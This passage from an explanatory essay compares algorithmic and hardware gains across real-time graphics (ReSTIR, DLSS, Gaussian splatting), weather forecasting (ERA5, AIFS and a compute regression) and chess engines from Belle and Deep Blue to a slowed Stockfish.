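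Merging works the same way. The program treats a neighbour's survivor as one new candidate. Its weight represents all the candidates the neighbour examined and is adjusted for the different surface. With five neighbours and two rounds of merging, a pixel does about 32 + 2 × 5 = 42 steps of work but can draw on up to 5² × 32 = 800 candidates. Earlier frames add more, but Bitterli and colleagues cap those frames' influence at 20 times the current frame's candidates so that outdated lamps don't dominate.

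Sharing samples between pixels can make the picture too dark near edges and shadows if the merge ignores that a lamp may be visible from one pixel and hidden from its neighbour. Bitterli and colleagues built a biased version that accepts this darkening and an unbiased one that removes it by tracing extra shadow rays.

The comparison used one type of GPU, an RTX 2080 Ti, for every scene except one that needed more memory. The unbiased version reached the same error 6 to 60 times as fast as earlier methods, and the biased version 35 to 65 times as fast. Because the machine and the error are fixed, these factors are compute-equivalent gains measured in time. In an underground station with about 23,000 glowing triangles, the same resampling without sharing took 20.2 milliseconds and had an average relative error of 1.16. The unbiased version took 16.8 milliseconds and had an error of 0.45, and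 the biased version took 16.7 milliseconds and had an error of 0.25.

As with film denoisers, the bias matters more as compute grows. The unbiased version usually starts to do better than the biased one at around one second per frame, which is longer than a game can spend on a frame.

Even a sixfold gain from ReSTIR is far more than the RTX 5070's 1.7× gain over the RTX 3070, but it applies only to light that arrives directly from lamps at the first surface a camera ray hits, while the hardware gain applies to whole games. ReSTIR also depends on fast ray tracing. Eight rays for each of the two million pixels in a 1,920-by-1,080 picture make about 17 million rays per frame, so the experiments used GPUs with ray-tracing units.

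### Denoising, upscaling and generated frames

ReSTIR's pictures still contain noise, which games remove with neural networks. In DLSS, Nvidia's set of such programs, a network turns a small, noisy picture into a large, clean one, using earlier frames and data on how surfaces have moved. Nvidia compares the results with reference pictures made from tens of thousands of samples per pixel. Bitterli and colleagues showed that ReSTIR's better samples help a denoiser, which can't restore a detail missing from its input. But ReSTIR shares samples between pixels, and Nvidia notes that this correlates their errors, which makes them harder to remove. The speed-ups from ReSTIR and the network therefore can't simply be multiplied.

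The newer network that Nvidia introduced with DLSS 4 in 2025 performs four times as many computations as the old one in a similar amount of time. It uses 8-bit numbers and runs on circuits designed for them. The better picture came from more computation, which added almost no time. Neither the operation count nor the running time includes the compute Nvidia used to train the network.

In frame generation, the GPU renders two frames and a network predicts up to three more to show between them. The network uses the motion of surfaces and the differences between the two rendered frames. The surface motion data are wrong for reflections, shadows and on-screen text, so the network has to estimate how these move from the rendered frames.

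Nvidia (2025) advertised that DLSS 4 generates 15 of every 16 pixels. If upscaling doubles the width and height, the GPU renders a quarter of the pixels in each frame it renders, and if it also renders only one frame in four, it renders a sixteenth of all pixels. The advertised speed-up was about 8×, not 16×. Some work doesn't shrink with the number of pixels, and the GPU has to run five neural networks for every frame it renders.

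Generating frames can reduce the number the GPU renders. On an RTX 5070, KitGuru measured 100 frames a second in *Hogwarts Legacy* before turning on frame generation, and 234 with three generated frames per rendered one. The GPU rendered only a quarter of those 234, or about 58 a second. Latency, the delay between a player's action and its effect on the screen, rose from 25.6 to 38.9 milliseconds. Some extra delay is unavoidable, because the program needs two rendered frames to generate the ones in between, and has to hold back the second until it has shown them.

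### The $549 card and the $1,599 card

In January 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the RTX 5070 at $549 and said it matched the performance of the RTX 4090, which had launched at $1,599. Fortune (2025) quotes him as calling this "impossible without artificial intelligence." The comparison counted displayed frames, and the RTX 5070 could generate three frames for each one it rendered, while the RTX 4090 could generate only one.

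KitGuru tested the claim in *Alan Wake 2*. The third row of this table follows from the first two:

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5070 |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed frames per second | 145 | 131 |
| Generated frames per rendered frame | 1 | 3 |
| Rendered frames per second | about 72 | about 33 |
| Latency | 41.3 ms | 89 ms |

The displayed rates differ by 10%, but the RTX 4090 rendered more than twice as many frames and responded in less than half the time. With frame generation off, KitGuru found the RTX 5070 40% to 50% slower than the RTX 4090, depending on the game. In TechSpot's test of 16 games, reported in 80 Level's *Tests Show That NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Not Even Close*, the RTX 4090 was 63% faster, which makes the RTX 5070 39% slower. The RTX 4070 Super, which sold for slightly more a year earlier, is a fairer comparison, and KitGuru measured a 1% difference between it and the RTX 5070.

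Huang's claim was partly right about smoothness. A writer for PCGamesN who tried both cards side by side at the launch struggled to tell them apart. Frame generation therefore has a real compute-equivalent gain when measured by how smooth the motion looks, perhaps close to 2 in *Alan Wake 2*, but the gain is below 1 when measured by how quickly the game responds, because frame generation slows the response. It also uses memory, which was often why the RTX 5070 ran out of its 12 gigabytes and became extremely slow in a few games.

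Nvidia's newer claims need the same correction. DLSS 5, released in September 2026, uses a network to add more realistic lighting and materials to a game's picture. Nvidia (2026) advertised up to 370 frames a second for it in a basketball game, at 4K (3,840 by 2,160 pixels) on an RTX 5090. Five of every six frames were generated, according to the footnotes cited in TechSpot's *This Is How DLSS 5 Actually Performs (According to Nvidia)*. The RTX 5090 therefore rendered about 62 frames a second, and the cheaper RTX 5080 rendered about 39.

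Six weeks later Nvidia replaced the network with one that was twice as fast, according to its *DLSS 5 Comes To Hogwarts Legacy & RTX Spark* (2026). TechSpot's *DLSS 5 Just Got a Lot Faster, but Is It Worth Using?* reports that the new network is nearly twice as fast across the same range of cards. Since the hardware did not change, this is an algorithmic gain of almost 2 for that step, if the pictures are equally good. The gain for a whole frame is smaller. If the network took 8 of 16 milliseconds, halving its time would cut the frame to 12 milliseconds and raise the frame rate by a third. Picture quality is also harder to compare than for a denoiser, because a network that changes a game's lighting has no obvious correct picture to match.

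### Rebuilding a scene from photographs

Researchers who reconstruct scenes from photographs test a program by giving it some photographs of a place and measuring how closely it can reproduce others that they held back. They often run competing methods on the same GPU, so scene reconstruction is one of the clearest cases of algorithmic gain in graphics.

NeRF (2020), short for neural radiance field, stores a scene in a neural network that takes a position and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To draw a pixel, the program evaluates the network at many points along a ray and blends the results. Training adjusts the network until its pictures match photographs of the scene. Instant NGP (2022) moves most of the stored information into tables, so each point needs only a lookup and a very small network. Gaussian splatting (2023) replaces the network with a large number of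 soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs, which the program projects onto the screen, sorts by depth and blends. GPUs do this quickly, and the program spends no time on empty space.

*3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023) compares splatting with both of the earlier approaches. For the NeRF family it uses Mip-NeRF 360, a refined version that then had the best image quality. All times are for an Nvidia A6000 GPU, except those for Mip-NeRF 360, which ran separately and has a converted training time:

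| Method | Training time | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| Mip-NeRF 360 | 48 hours | best at the time |
| Instant NGP | about 5 to 8 minutes | lower |
| Gaussian splatting, stopped early | 5 to 10 minutes | similar to Instant NGP |
| Gaussian splatting, fully trained | 35 to 45 minutes | similar to Mip-NeRF 360 |

Compared with Mip-NeRF 360, splatting has a compute-equivalent gain of 64 to 82 in training. The gain in rendering is larger, because Mip-NeRF 360 took 10 seconds per frame, and even 30 frames a second, a common minimum for real-time graphics, would be 300 times as fast. Compared with Instant NGP, splatting has a training gain of about 1 at the quality Instant NGP can reach. Above that quality, the gain has no finite value, because further training did not bring Instant NGP up to splatting's quality.

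The training times also leave out the step that produces the sparse set of 3D points splatting starts from. Another program obtains these points by matching details between photographs. *Relaxing Accurate Initialization Constraint for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2024) timed this step at about 19 minutes for one standard set of scenes, on top of 42 minutes of training. NeRF methods can skip it if the camera positions are already known. Counting it only for splatting would lower the gain over Mip-NeRF 360 on those scenes from about 69 times to 47 times.

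Which splatting method leads now depends on whether one measures image quality or training speed. For image quality, *Eulerian Gaussian Splatting using Hashed Probability Pyramids* (2026) still uses 3DGS-MCMC, a method from 2024, as its state-of-the-art reference. That method adds random noise to the blobs' positions during training so that they spread to where they are needed. According to *3D Gaussian Splatting as Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024), each training step takes 80 milliseconds instead of 76, but the method reaches a given quality sooner. For training speed, *Laplacian Frequency Hierarchies for Efficient 3D Gaussian Splatting Training* (2026) names FastGS as the recent leader, and *SprintGS* (November 2026) builds on FastGS. *SprintGS* has a fast version and a high-quality version with settings that produce two to three times as many blobs.

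*Eulerian Gaussian Splatting* compares methods after the same number of training steps, but those steps don't all take the same amount of compute. Its own method takes about 3.5 hours for 35,000 steps on an H200, or 0.36 seconds per step. The original splatting method took about 0.08 seconds per step on the A6000, a much older and slower GPU. The new method could therefore produce a better picture after equal steps but a worse one after equal time. The extra time does have a benefit, since the method starts from random points and doesn't need the 3D points from the matching program.

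### Interactive video

A scene made of blobs can look like a photograph from every angle the cameras covered and still contain no objects. It doesn't record that a chair is separate from the floor or would fall if tipped. A game engine (the program that runs a game's world) stores such facts explicitly and generates the picture from them.

Learned world models generate the picture without an explicit record of the scene. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, produces video from a text description at 24 frames a second while the user moves around in the scene. It predicts each frame from the earlier frames and the user's actions. Its frame rate is not comparable with a game's, because a game engine also keeps track of objects that are off screen. If a player puts a cup on a table, leaves the room and returns an hour later, the cup is still there because the engine has stored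 its position. A world model has to reproduce the cup from whatever information about earlier frames it retains.

A convincing picture is weak evidence of how much of the scene a model represents, because training rewards frames that resemble real video, and viewers notice blur and flicker more easily than wrong physics. For example, two balls dropped from heights of one and four metres should land after 0.45 and 0.90 seconds, or 11 and 22 frames at 24 frames a second. If both landed after 15 frames, each fall might look natural on its own, but the two together would be inconsistent with gravity. A test of physical consistency has to measure such relationships across many scenes, including heights and objects that were rare in the training video. Otherwise a model could pass by reproducing falls similar to those in its training video, and a higher score might come from more video rather than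 a better method.

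## Weather forecasting and physical simulation

A weather service finds out within days how wrong its forecast was. The US weather agency NOAA has records of its forecast errors since the 1970s and of its computers since the 1950s. Thompson, Ge and Manso used such records in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) to estimate how much of the progress in weather forecasting and four other fields came from compute. Judging their estimate requires knowing how a forecasting program uses extra compute.

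### How a forecast is made

The standard method, numerical weather prediction, divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity of each cell. The program uses equations for the movement of air and heat to calculate how each cell will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. A thundercloud is much smaller than a cell 30 kilometres wide, so the program has to estimate its effects with a formula. Forecasters call these formulas part of the model's physics, and improving them is one kind of algorithmic gain.

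The program also needs a starting state, and no instrument measures every cell. Data assimilation fills the gaps by combining new observations with the previous short forecast. Bell (2026), in *Reanalysis methods at ECMWF*, describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) does this. Leaving out corrections for faulty instruments, its program looks for the state x that minimises

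J(x) = (x − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x_b) + (y − h(x))ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − h(x))

Here x_b is the earlier forecast, y is the set of observations, and h(x) is what the instruments would measure if the true state were x. B and R describe the expected errors of the forecast and the observations. Suppose the forecast for a single temperature was 10°C with an error variance of 1, and a thermometer reads 13°C with an error variance of 2. Then J = (x − 10)² + (x − 13)²/2, which is smallest at 11°C, closer to the forecast because its error variance is smaller. B also describes how errors in neighbouring places are correlated, so one balloon's reading can correct the forecast in the cells around it.

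### What a finer grid costs

Halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions gives eight times as many cells. The time step must also shrink, because in a simple scheme the air must not cross more than one cell per step. With a wind of 100 metres a second and cells 10 kilometres wide, a step can last at most 100 seconds. With 5-kilometre cells the limit is 50 seconds, so the program needs twice as many steps and the total computation rises 16-fold. Thompson and colleagues give an eightfold increase, which counts the extra cells but not the extra steps.

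ECMWF cut its horizontal grid spacing from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. By the same arithmetic, that takes about 540 times as many columns of cells and 23 times as many time steps, or nearly 13,000 times the compute, even with no added vertical layers. A better method can reduce this compute. ECMWF's program calculates where the air arriving in each cell came from, which lets it take longer time steps than the simple rule allows.

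Forecasters can also use compute to run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states that shows how uncertain the outcome is. An ensemble easily takes 50 to 100 times as much compute as a single forecast.

### Five fields and one regression

For each field, Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

The slope b is the improvement associated with a tenfold increase in compute. They treated R², the fraction of the variation in performance that the line accounts for, as the share explained by compute.

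| Field | Data | Change with 10× compute | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 results, from programs of 1957 to 2019 | +242 Elo | 88% |
| Go | 104 results since 1990 | +246 Elo | 49% |
| Weather | 18 to 22 values of NOAA's temperature error for each forecast length | −0.30 to −0.36°F | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 programs | +6.7 points out of 100 for similarity to the real shape | 87% |
| Oil exploration | 33 results from BP's offshore exploration wells | +43 percentage points in drilling success | 85% |

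The average error in NOAA's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. NOAA's compute grew by about 50% a year, or tenfold roughly every six years. In a regression of error on compute, each tenfold increase was associated with a drop of a third of a degree, so reducing the error by a full degree took about a thousandfold increase. In a second regression, which uses the logarithm of the error, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 8%. At that rate, halving the error takes about 300 million times as much compute.

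Thompson and colleagues' main finding is that steady improvement in all five fields needed exponentially growing compute. Cheaper hardware made much of this growth affordable. If hardware stops getting cheaper, each improvement of the same size will cost several times as much as the last, and they expect progress to slow.

Some of the samples are weak. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, Thompson and colleagues found only five with usable figures for compute. They had meant to study four oil companies but dropped three because the data were sparse or implausible. For BP, the remaining company, they first removed a downward trend in the drilling success rate of 14 percentage points a year, which they attribute to the easy oil running out. That trend can't last long, because it would add up to 140 points over ten years and a success rate can't fall by more than 100.

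The chess regression measures compute by the number of positions a program examines per second. A programmer who makes the same search run faster on the same machine also raises that number, so the regression counts some algorithmic gains as compute.

### When compute and methods rise together

A high R² doesn't show that compute caused the improvement. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute lowers the forecast error by 0.15 degrees with the program unchanged, and over the same period programmers improve the method enough to lower it by another 0.15 degrees. The regression will give a fall of 0.3 degrees per tenfold increase and an R² of 100%, although half the gain came from methods. If methods improved just as steadily and compute contributed nothing, R² would still be 100%.

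A low R² is also hard to interpret. Go's R² of 49% is low partly because methods changed suddenly, as in 2006, when programs began judging positions by playing out many games at random, and partly because the estimated ratings contain errors. We therefore can't credit all of the other 51% to algorithms.

Thompson and colleagues recognise the problem and count "the algorithm changes needed to harness it" as part of compute's share. On this reading, the 94% includes both faster machines and the software written for them, and excludes only improvements unrelated to compute.

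Thompson and colleagues also argue that more compute causes better results. NOAA, for example, tests possible upgrades by letting a calculation that must normally finish in one hour run for two. Such tests are good evidence that extra compute helps, but the regression could still overstate how much. They add that buyers would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that made no difference. That is true, but buyers would have spent the same money on computers that improved results only with new programs.

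In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues compare changes from one observation to the next instead of long-term levels, so that two rising trends can't produce a correlation by themselves. The results are much weaker. For weather, only the three-day forecast still shows a significant effect, of 0.21°F per tenfold increase in computing power, with an R² of 37%. In chess, the effect falls from 242 to 93 Elo points and R² falls to 3%. The Go result is less affected, at 209 points and an R² of 24%. Thompson and colleagues note that this test is strict because it detects a gain only if a new computer helps immediately, while programmers may need time to take full advantage of it. But a gain that arrives only after programmers have adapted the software comes partly from the software.

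The appendix also has an experiment with the method held fixed. Rosetta@home, a project that predicts protein shapes on volunteers' computers, gave its program more compute. On the hardest proteins, a tenfold increase improved the predictions by 3%. The regression found a gain more than twice as large, 6.7 points, for the same kind of problem across different programs, including both versions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's learned system. The two uses of compute differ somewhat, because Rosetta@home only generated more candidate shapes for each protein. Still, the gap suggests that the regression attributed some of the gains from better programs to compute. Crossover experiments test this more directly for chess.

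### Forecasting old weather again

In a reanalysis, weather researchers apply one version of a forecasting program and its data assimilation to decades of observations, such as all those since 1979. This gives a consistent record of past weather, and they can start new forecasts from any date in it. Since the program and the grid stay the same, a forecast for 2010 can be more accurate than one for 1980 only because there were more or better observations, or because the weather was easier to predict.

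*Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system* (Källén and Magnusson, 2013) uses forecasts from ERA-Interim, a reanalysis made with ECMWF's 2006 program, to explain 30 years of progress. It combines these forecasts with a simple model of how errors grow from mistakes in the starting state and faults in the forecasting program. Most of the reduction in error came from improvements to the forecasting program, with a large contribution from better starting states around 2000. The growing number of observations contributed less. The study covers only the years since weather satellites became common, so it leaves out the effect of their arrival. It also covers only the middle of the atmosphere outside the tropics. Its largest category, improvements to the forecasting program, includes both finer grids, which take more computing power, and better physics, which may not.

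Additional observations can make a large difference where observations are scarce. According to Bell, ECMWF's current reanalysis, ERA5, uses about 17,000 observations a day for 1940 and 26 million a day for 2021. While preparing ERA5's successor, ECMWF ran a modern program with and without readings that an infrared instrument on the Nimbus-4 satellite made in 1970. The readings significantly improved the results for that summer in the southern hemisphere and the stratosphere. This gain came from the data, because the program was the same in both runs.

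ECMWF has also run forecasts that differed only in their starting state. *Use of ERA5 to Initialize Ensemble Re-forecasts* (2019) found that forecasts up to four weeks ahead were better when started from ERA5 than from ERA-Interim.

Comparing ERA5 with its predecessor on the same dates measures a decade of progress in the whole system. *Operational global reanalysis* (Hersbach, de Rosnay and colleagues, 2018) reports that ERA5, which uses the 2016 program, gains up to one day, so a six-day forecast can be as good as a five-day forecast was before. ERA5's grid has 31-kilometre spacing and 137 layers, compared with 79 kilometres and 60 layers. If the time step shrank in proportion to the spacing, the finer grid takes about 38 times the compute. ERA5 also has ten years of better methods and many reprocessed observations. Separating the effects of the grid, the methods and the observations would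 take a crossover experiment, with both programs on both grids.

During the preparation of ERA5, changing one assumption fixed an unexpected problem that extra compute had not. In test runs for the years after 2000, the new system clearly beat ERA-Interim, but for 1979 it did worse in the southern hemisphere, despite its finer grid and newer program. Hersbach and colleagues traced the problem to B, the description of forecast errors in the formula above. They had estimated B from the dense observations of 2016, so the program applied each observation's correction over too small an area. In 1979 there were few observations over the southern oceans, so large gaps remained uncorrected. The deficit disappeared when they used a new B estimated for 1979, with the same grid and observations.

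Some years are easier to forecast than others, and researchers could mistake the effect of an easy year for a gain from a better method or a faster computer. Fixed programs also help them correct for this. ECMWF once saw its forecast scores stop rising although each new version of its program had done better in tests, and suspected that the atmosphere had become harder to predict. Forecasts from a reanalysis can reveal such a change because they get worse in the same periods. For five-day temperature forecasts outside the tropics, ECMWF found that ERA5 forecasts capture 88% of the day-to-day variation in the errors of its main forecast.

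### Forecasts from neural networks

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, and ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) replace the equations of a physical model with a neural network. Both were first trained on ERA5, according to *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of such models for the South Asian monsoon. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025), AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and uses that prediction as input for the next step. A physical model needs steps of minutes, but AIFS covers ten days in 40 steps, which take about two and a half minutes on one GPU.

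Learned weather models now rival or outperform physical ones, as Moldovan and colleagues note, but their scores can overstate the quality of their forecasts. AIFS, one such model, was trained to minimise squared error. This measure penalises a forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place twice, once for missing the real storm and once for predicting one that did not occur. A blurred forecast avoids part of this double penalty, so the network learns to smooth out details at longer range. An earlier version of AIFS predicted light rain too often and heavy rain too rarely.

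That version also predicted negative rainfall, a milder case of the physical inconsistency that learned world models can show. The current design sets negative values to zero both in training and in use, and Moldovan and colleagues report that such constraints substantially improve the rain forecasts. The change takes almost no compute. The update also added more years of training data and a new training schedule, so its better scores for the upper atmosphere do not come purely from changes in architecture.

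ECMWF has run AIFS operationally since February 2025 and a version that produces 51-forecast ensembles since July 2025. It still runs its physical model alongside them. On 4 December 2026, ECMWF announced experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) reports that the new model used for these forecasts matches the physical ensemble from the second week to the sixth and has much smaller systematic errors. The model also predicts storm activity in the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pattern of tropical weather that moves slowly eastward, about eight days further ahead.

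*Beyond Resolution* (2025), a review of weather data for renewable energy in the Alps, reports that AIFS is about 1,000 times as energy-efficient as conventional systems. This is not a compute-equivalent gain, because AIFS uses a coarser grid than the physical model, about 0.25 degrees compared with 0.1 degrees. Running the physical model on the coarser grid would cut its computation by a factor of about 16, but would also make it less accurate. When accuracy is measured by squared error in upper-air winds and temperatures, the fair comparison may be with the physical model at full resolution. For heavy rain, where smoothing makes AIFS less accurate, the gain would be smaller.

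### The cost of the training data

Training AIFS takes little energy compared with what its forecasts could save. Training lasts about three days, with each copy of the network on four GPUs and 16 examples per training step. If 16 copies ran at once, training would take 64 GPUs and about 4,600 GPU-hours, as much as 110,000 ten-day AIFS forecasts. If each physical forecast uses 1,000 times the energy of a learned one, the same energy would run only about 110 physical forecasts. A service that replaced four physical forecasts a day with AIFS would save that much energy in about a month.

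The training data took much longer to produce. ECMWF started work on ERA5 in January 2016 and completed the years from 1979 onwards in October 2018. According to Hersbach and colleagues, ECMWF divided the period among several parallel runs, each covering about seven days of past weather per day. At that speed, a single run would need more than six years to cover 1979 to 2022, the period used to train AIFS. For each day of past weather, ECMWF assimilated the observations once on the full grid and ten more times on a coarser one to estimate the uncertainty. The small amount of computation per forecast does not include this work, much as the efficiency of a distilled language model does not account for the training of its teacher.

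How much of the computing behind ERA5 to attribute to AIFS depends on the question. ECMWF made ERA5 mainly for climate monitoring and research, and Bell reports more than 200,000 users. For a weather service choosing between two models today, the reanalysis already exists, and each additional network can use it with almost no further simulation. But if the question is whether neural networks could have replaced physical simulation from the beginning, the simulation that produced their training data has to count.

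AIFS also depends on the physical model every day, because data assimilation with that model supplies its starting state. Its next training set may be produced the same way. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) announces a successor to ERA5 with a 14-kilometre grid. The first part should appear towards the end of 2027. If learned models improve when they train on ERA6, the gain will come from data that took a great deal of simulation to produce.

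ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP, a newer prototype version of AIFS that learns only from measurements by satellites, weather stations, balloons, aircraft and ships, without the reanalysis. It processes the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour blocks and then predicts what the instruments will measure next, with no starting state from the physical model. ECMWF now runs it in real time at two resolutions, though with only some of the available instruments. The finer version has the same grid as AIFS, so comparing their errors on the same days would give a first estimate of how much AIFS gains from decades of physical simulation.

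## Chess engines and logic solvers: old programs on new machines

Researchers can test an old chess program with only a computer and an opponent, whereas to repeat an old weather forecast they need the original program, a computer that can run it and the observations of the time. Many chess programs from the 1990s still run, as do some old solvers, which are programs that search for answers to logic puzzles and planning problems written as formulas. In both chess and logic solving, researchers have run new programs on old or slowed machines, and some have also run old programs on new ones.

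### How a chess program searches

A classical chess program, or engine, chooses a move in four steps:

1. Generate every legal move, every legal reply to each of them, and so on to a chosen depth. One move by one player is a ply.
2. Score each final position with an evaluation function. A simple one counts a pawn as 1 and a rook as 5, and adds corrections for such things as an exposed king.
3. Work backwards from the final positions. Where the program is to move, take the highest score among the possible moves. Where the opponent is to move, take the lowest.
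4. Skip any branch that can no longer change the choice. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning.

Suppose the program has calculated that one move keeps the game level. It then examines a second move and finds that the first reply it checks wins the opponent a rook. The second move is now worth −5 at best, so the program can ignore the other replies.

If each position has b legal moves, a plain search to depth d ends in b^d positions. Alpha-beta pruning cuts this to about b^(d/2) if the program always examines the best moves first, so the same compute reaches twice the depth. With 36 moves per position, a plain search of 4 plies ends in 1.7 million positions. Ideal pruning reaches 8 plies with about the same compute, whereas a plain search to that depth would end in 2.8 trillion positions.

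If a plain search takes compute C, alpha-beta pruning cuts that to about √C when moves are ordered perfectly, so the compute-equivalent gain is also about √C. That gain is about 1,300 at 4 plies and 1.7 million at 8, which makes pruning a scale-dependent improvement. Real programs order their moves imperfectly and gain less.

Each further ply multiplies the computation needed for an ideally pruned search by √36, or 6. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), an early survey of how fast algorithms improve, cites a matching estimate that a sixfold increase in speed lets an engine search one ply deeper.

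### What an extra ply is worth

At Bell Laboratories, Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built Belle, a chess machine with special circuits for generating moves and evaluating positions. By 1980 it could examine 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Thompson measured the value of search depth by having Belle play copies of itself that searched one ply less. The copies were otherwise identical, so the results isolated the effect of compute.

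*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reviews these experiments. In the first, published in 1982, each extra ply added an average of 246 Elo points at depths of 3 to 8. In the second, a year later, the average was 217 points at depths of 4 to 9. If each extra ply took six times the compute, each doubling of compute added roughly 84 to 95 points.

Each match had only 20 games. A score of 75% over 20 games has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/20), or about 10 percentage points, so the program's true scoring rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%, a lead of 42 to 478 Elo points. Heinz concluded that neither Thompson's matches nor later ones by other researchers could show whether the gain per ply shrinks.

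Heinz then ran 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, a commercial engine, that differed by one ply of search depth. The gain from the extra ply fell from 169 points for the seventh ply to 84 for the twelfth. As depth increased, the deeper version still lost only about a tenth of its games, but it won fewer and drew more. The decline is statistically solid, though matches between copies of one program may not show how much it would gain against other opponents.

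### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It ran on a 30-node supercomputer with 16 chess chips per node. Each chip had circuits for generating moves, evaluating positions and controlling the search. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, gives the speed of one chip as 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together the 480 chips could have searched about a billion positions a second, but the machine averaged 200 million. One likely reason is that alpha-beta pruning is hard to divide among processors, because it uses the result of one branch to decide what to skip in the next.

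Hsu, who designed the chips, nevertheless called speed secondary. The team's slides for the Hot Chips conference describe a plan to include every evaluation term found in chess books, along with terms for the known weaknesses of computers. A chip can compute many such terms in parallel, whereas each added term would slow down a program on an ordinary processor. The special hardware therefore allowed the machine to use more chess knowledge as well as examine more positions.

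An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 while examining 100 million positions a second. According to BYTE magazine's *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, IBM then improved the hardware and made it possible to adjust the evaluation between games. Deep Blue's score rose from 2 points out of 6 to 3.5, equivalent to about 180 Elo points. Doubling the speed would probably account for less than half of that. This fits the team's emphasis on evaluation, but two six-game matches are far too few to establish it.

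### Speed or intelligence

IBM said on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf (1997) objected in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* that tree search with a heuristic evaluation was one of the field's oldest techniques, developed largely for chess. IBM seemed to equate AI with imitating human thought, and Korf suspected that the company also wanted to avoid a label with a bad reputation.

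John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, accepted that Deep Blue was a product of the field but thought it had taught researchers little. In *AI as Sport* (1997), he recalled the saying that chess is the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. McCarthy complained that chess programmers had behaved like geneticists who spent their careers breeding fruit flies for races. They had dropped ideas that harder problems would require, such as selecting a few promising moves, reusing a lesson from a similar position, and dividing the board into parts to analyse separately. Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player, which McCarthy took as a measure of how little researchers understood.

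*The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989) describes an endgame in which White wins by walking the king around a chain of pawns and capturing one of them, which takes at most 10 moves. A human player sees the plan and checks only whether Black can interfere. Engines in 1989 found the right move by searching for 3 to 20 seconds. If White's king started further away, so that the win took 14 moves, the problem would be no harder for a human with the plan, but a search would have to go eight plies deeper. Storing positions already examined limits the extra computation here because so few pieces can move, but a crowded position would require much more. The growth in computation as a problem gets longer is therefore better evidence of how a program solves it than a single success.

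The computer scientist Drew McDermott also considered Deep Blue unintelligent, but his reason was that it could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) rejects the argument that a "blind" search can't be intelligent. He argues that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not intelligent themselves, and that neurons are just as blind as chess chips. People are also unaware of most of what their brains do, so they can't tell by introspection how much a grandmaster computes.

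The three agree on what the machine did but disagree about whether intelligence depends on the technique, the amount of computation or the range of tasks. Only McCarthy's criterion led to a prediction about compute, namely that champion-level play was possible with "enormously less computation". McCarthy suggested testing this prediction in tournaments with strict limits, such as one second per move on a single computer design.

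### A modern engine on an old machine

Slowing down a modern engine tests the same prediction. *Measuring hardware overhang*, an August 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, imitated slower machines by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a strong 2016 engine without a neural network, could examine. Stockfish matched Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory.

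The experimenter had estimated the speed of old machines from general processor ratings. A second post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used measured speeds of Stockfish on old processors and moved the date to 1997. The PC engines of the time reached that level only around 2006, about ten years later than the better software would have.

In the second post, Stockfish 8 was rated 3,302 when it examined 17.5 million positions per move, 2,977 with 137,000 and 2,802 with 68,000. By interpolation, it needed about 83,000 to play at 2,850. Deep Blue examined about 36 billion at three minutes a move, over 400,000 times as many for roughly the same strength, though a position may take different amounts of work in the two systems. McCarthy was right about the amount of computation, but Stockfish reduced it mainly with better pruning and evaluation, and without human-style plans.

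The date is much less certain than the size of the gain. At the speeds given in the post, a 1995 Pentium (6,200 positions a second) could examine 83,000 positions in 13 seconds, and a 1989 386 (1,000 a second) could do so in 83 seconds, within the three minutes per move of a tournament game. By these figures, the date could be well before 1997. But the ratings of the slow versions depend on a chain of matches in which Stockfish played itself, so errors accumulate, and ratings from computer tournaments are only loosely comparable with human ones. The experimenter also acknowledged in a discussion of the first post that Stockfish had used a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486.

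Modern computers also helped to make Stockfish. Its developers test changes by running thousands of fast games, and nobody could have run so many at that strength in 1994. The experiment shows what an old machine could have done with today's software, but not whether programmers at the time could have written it.

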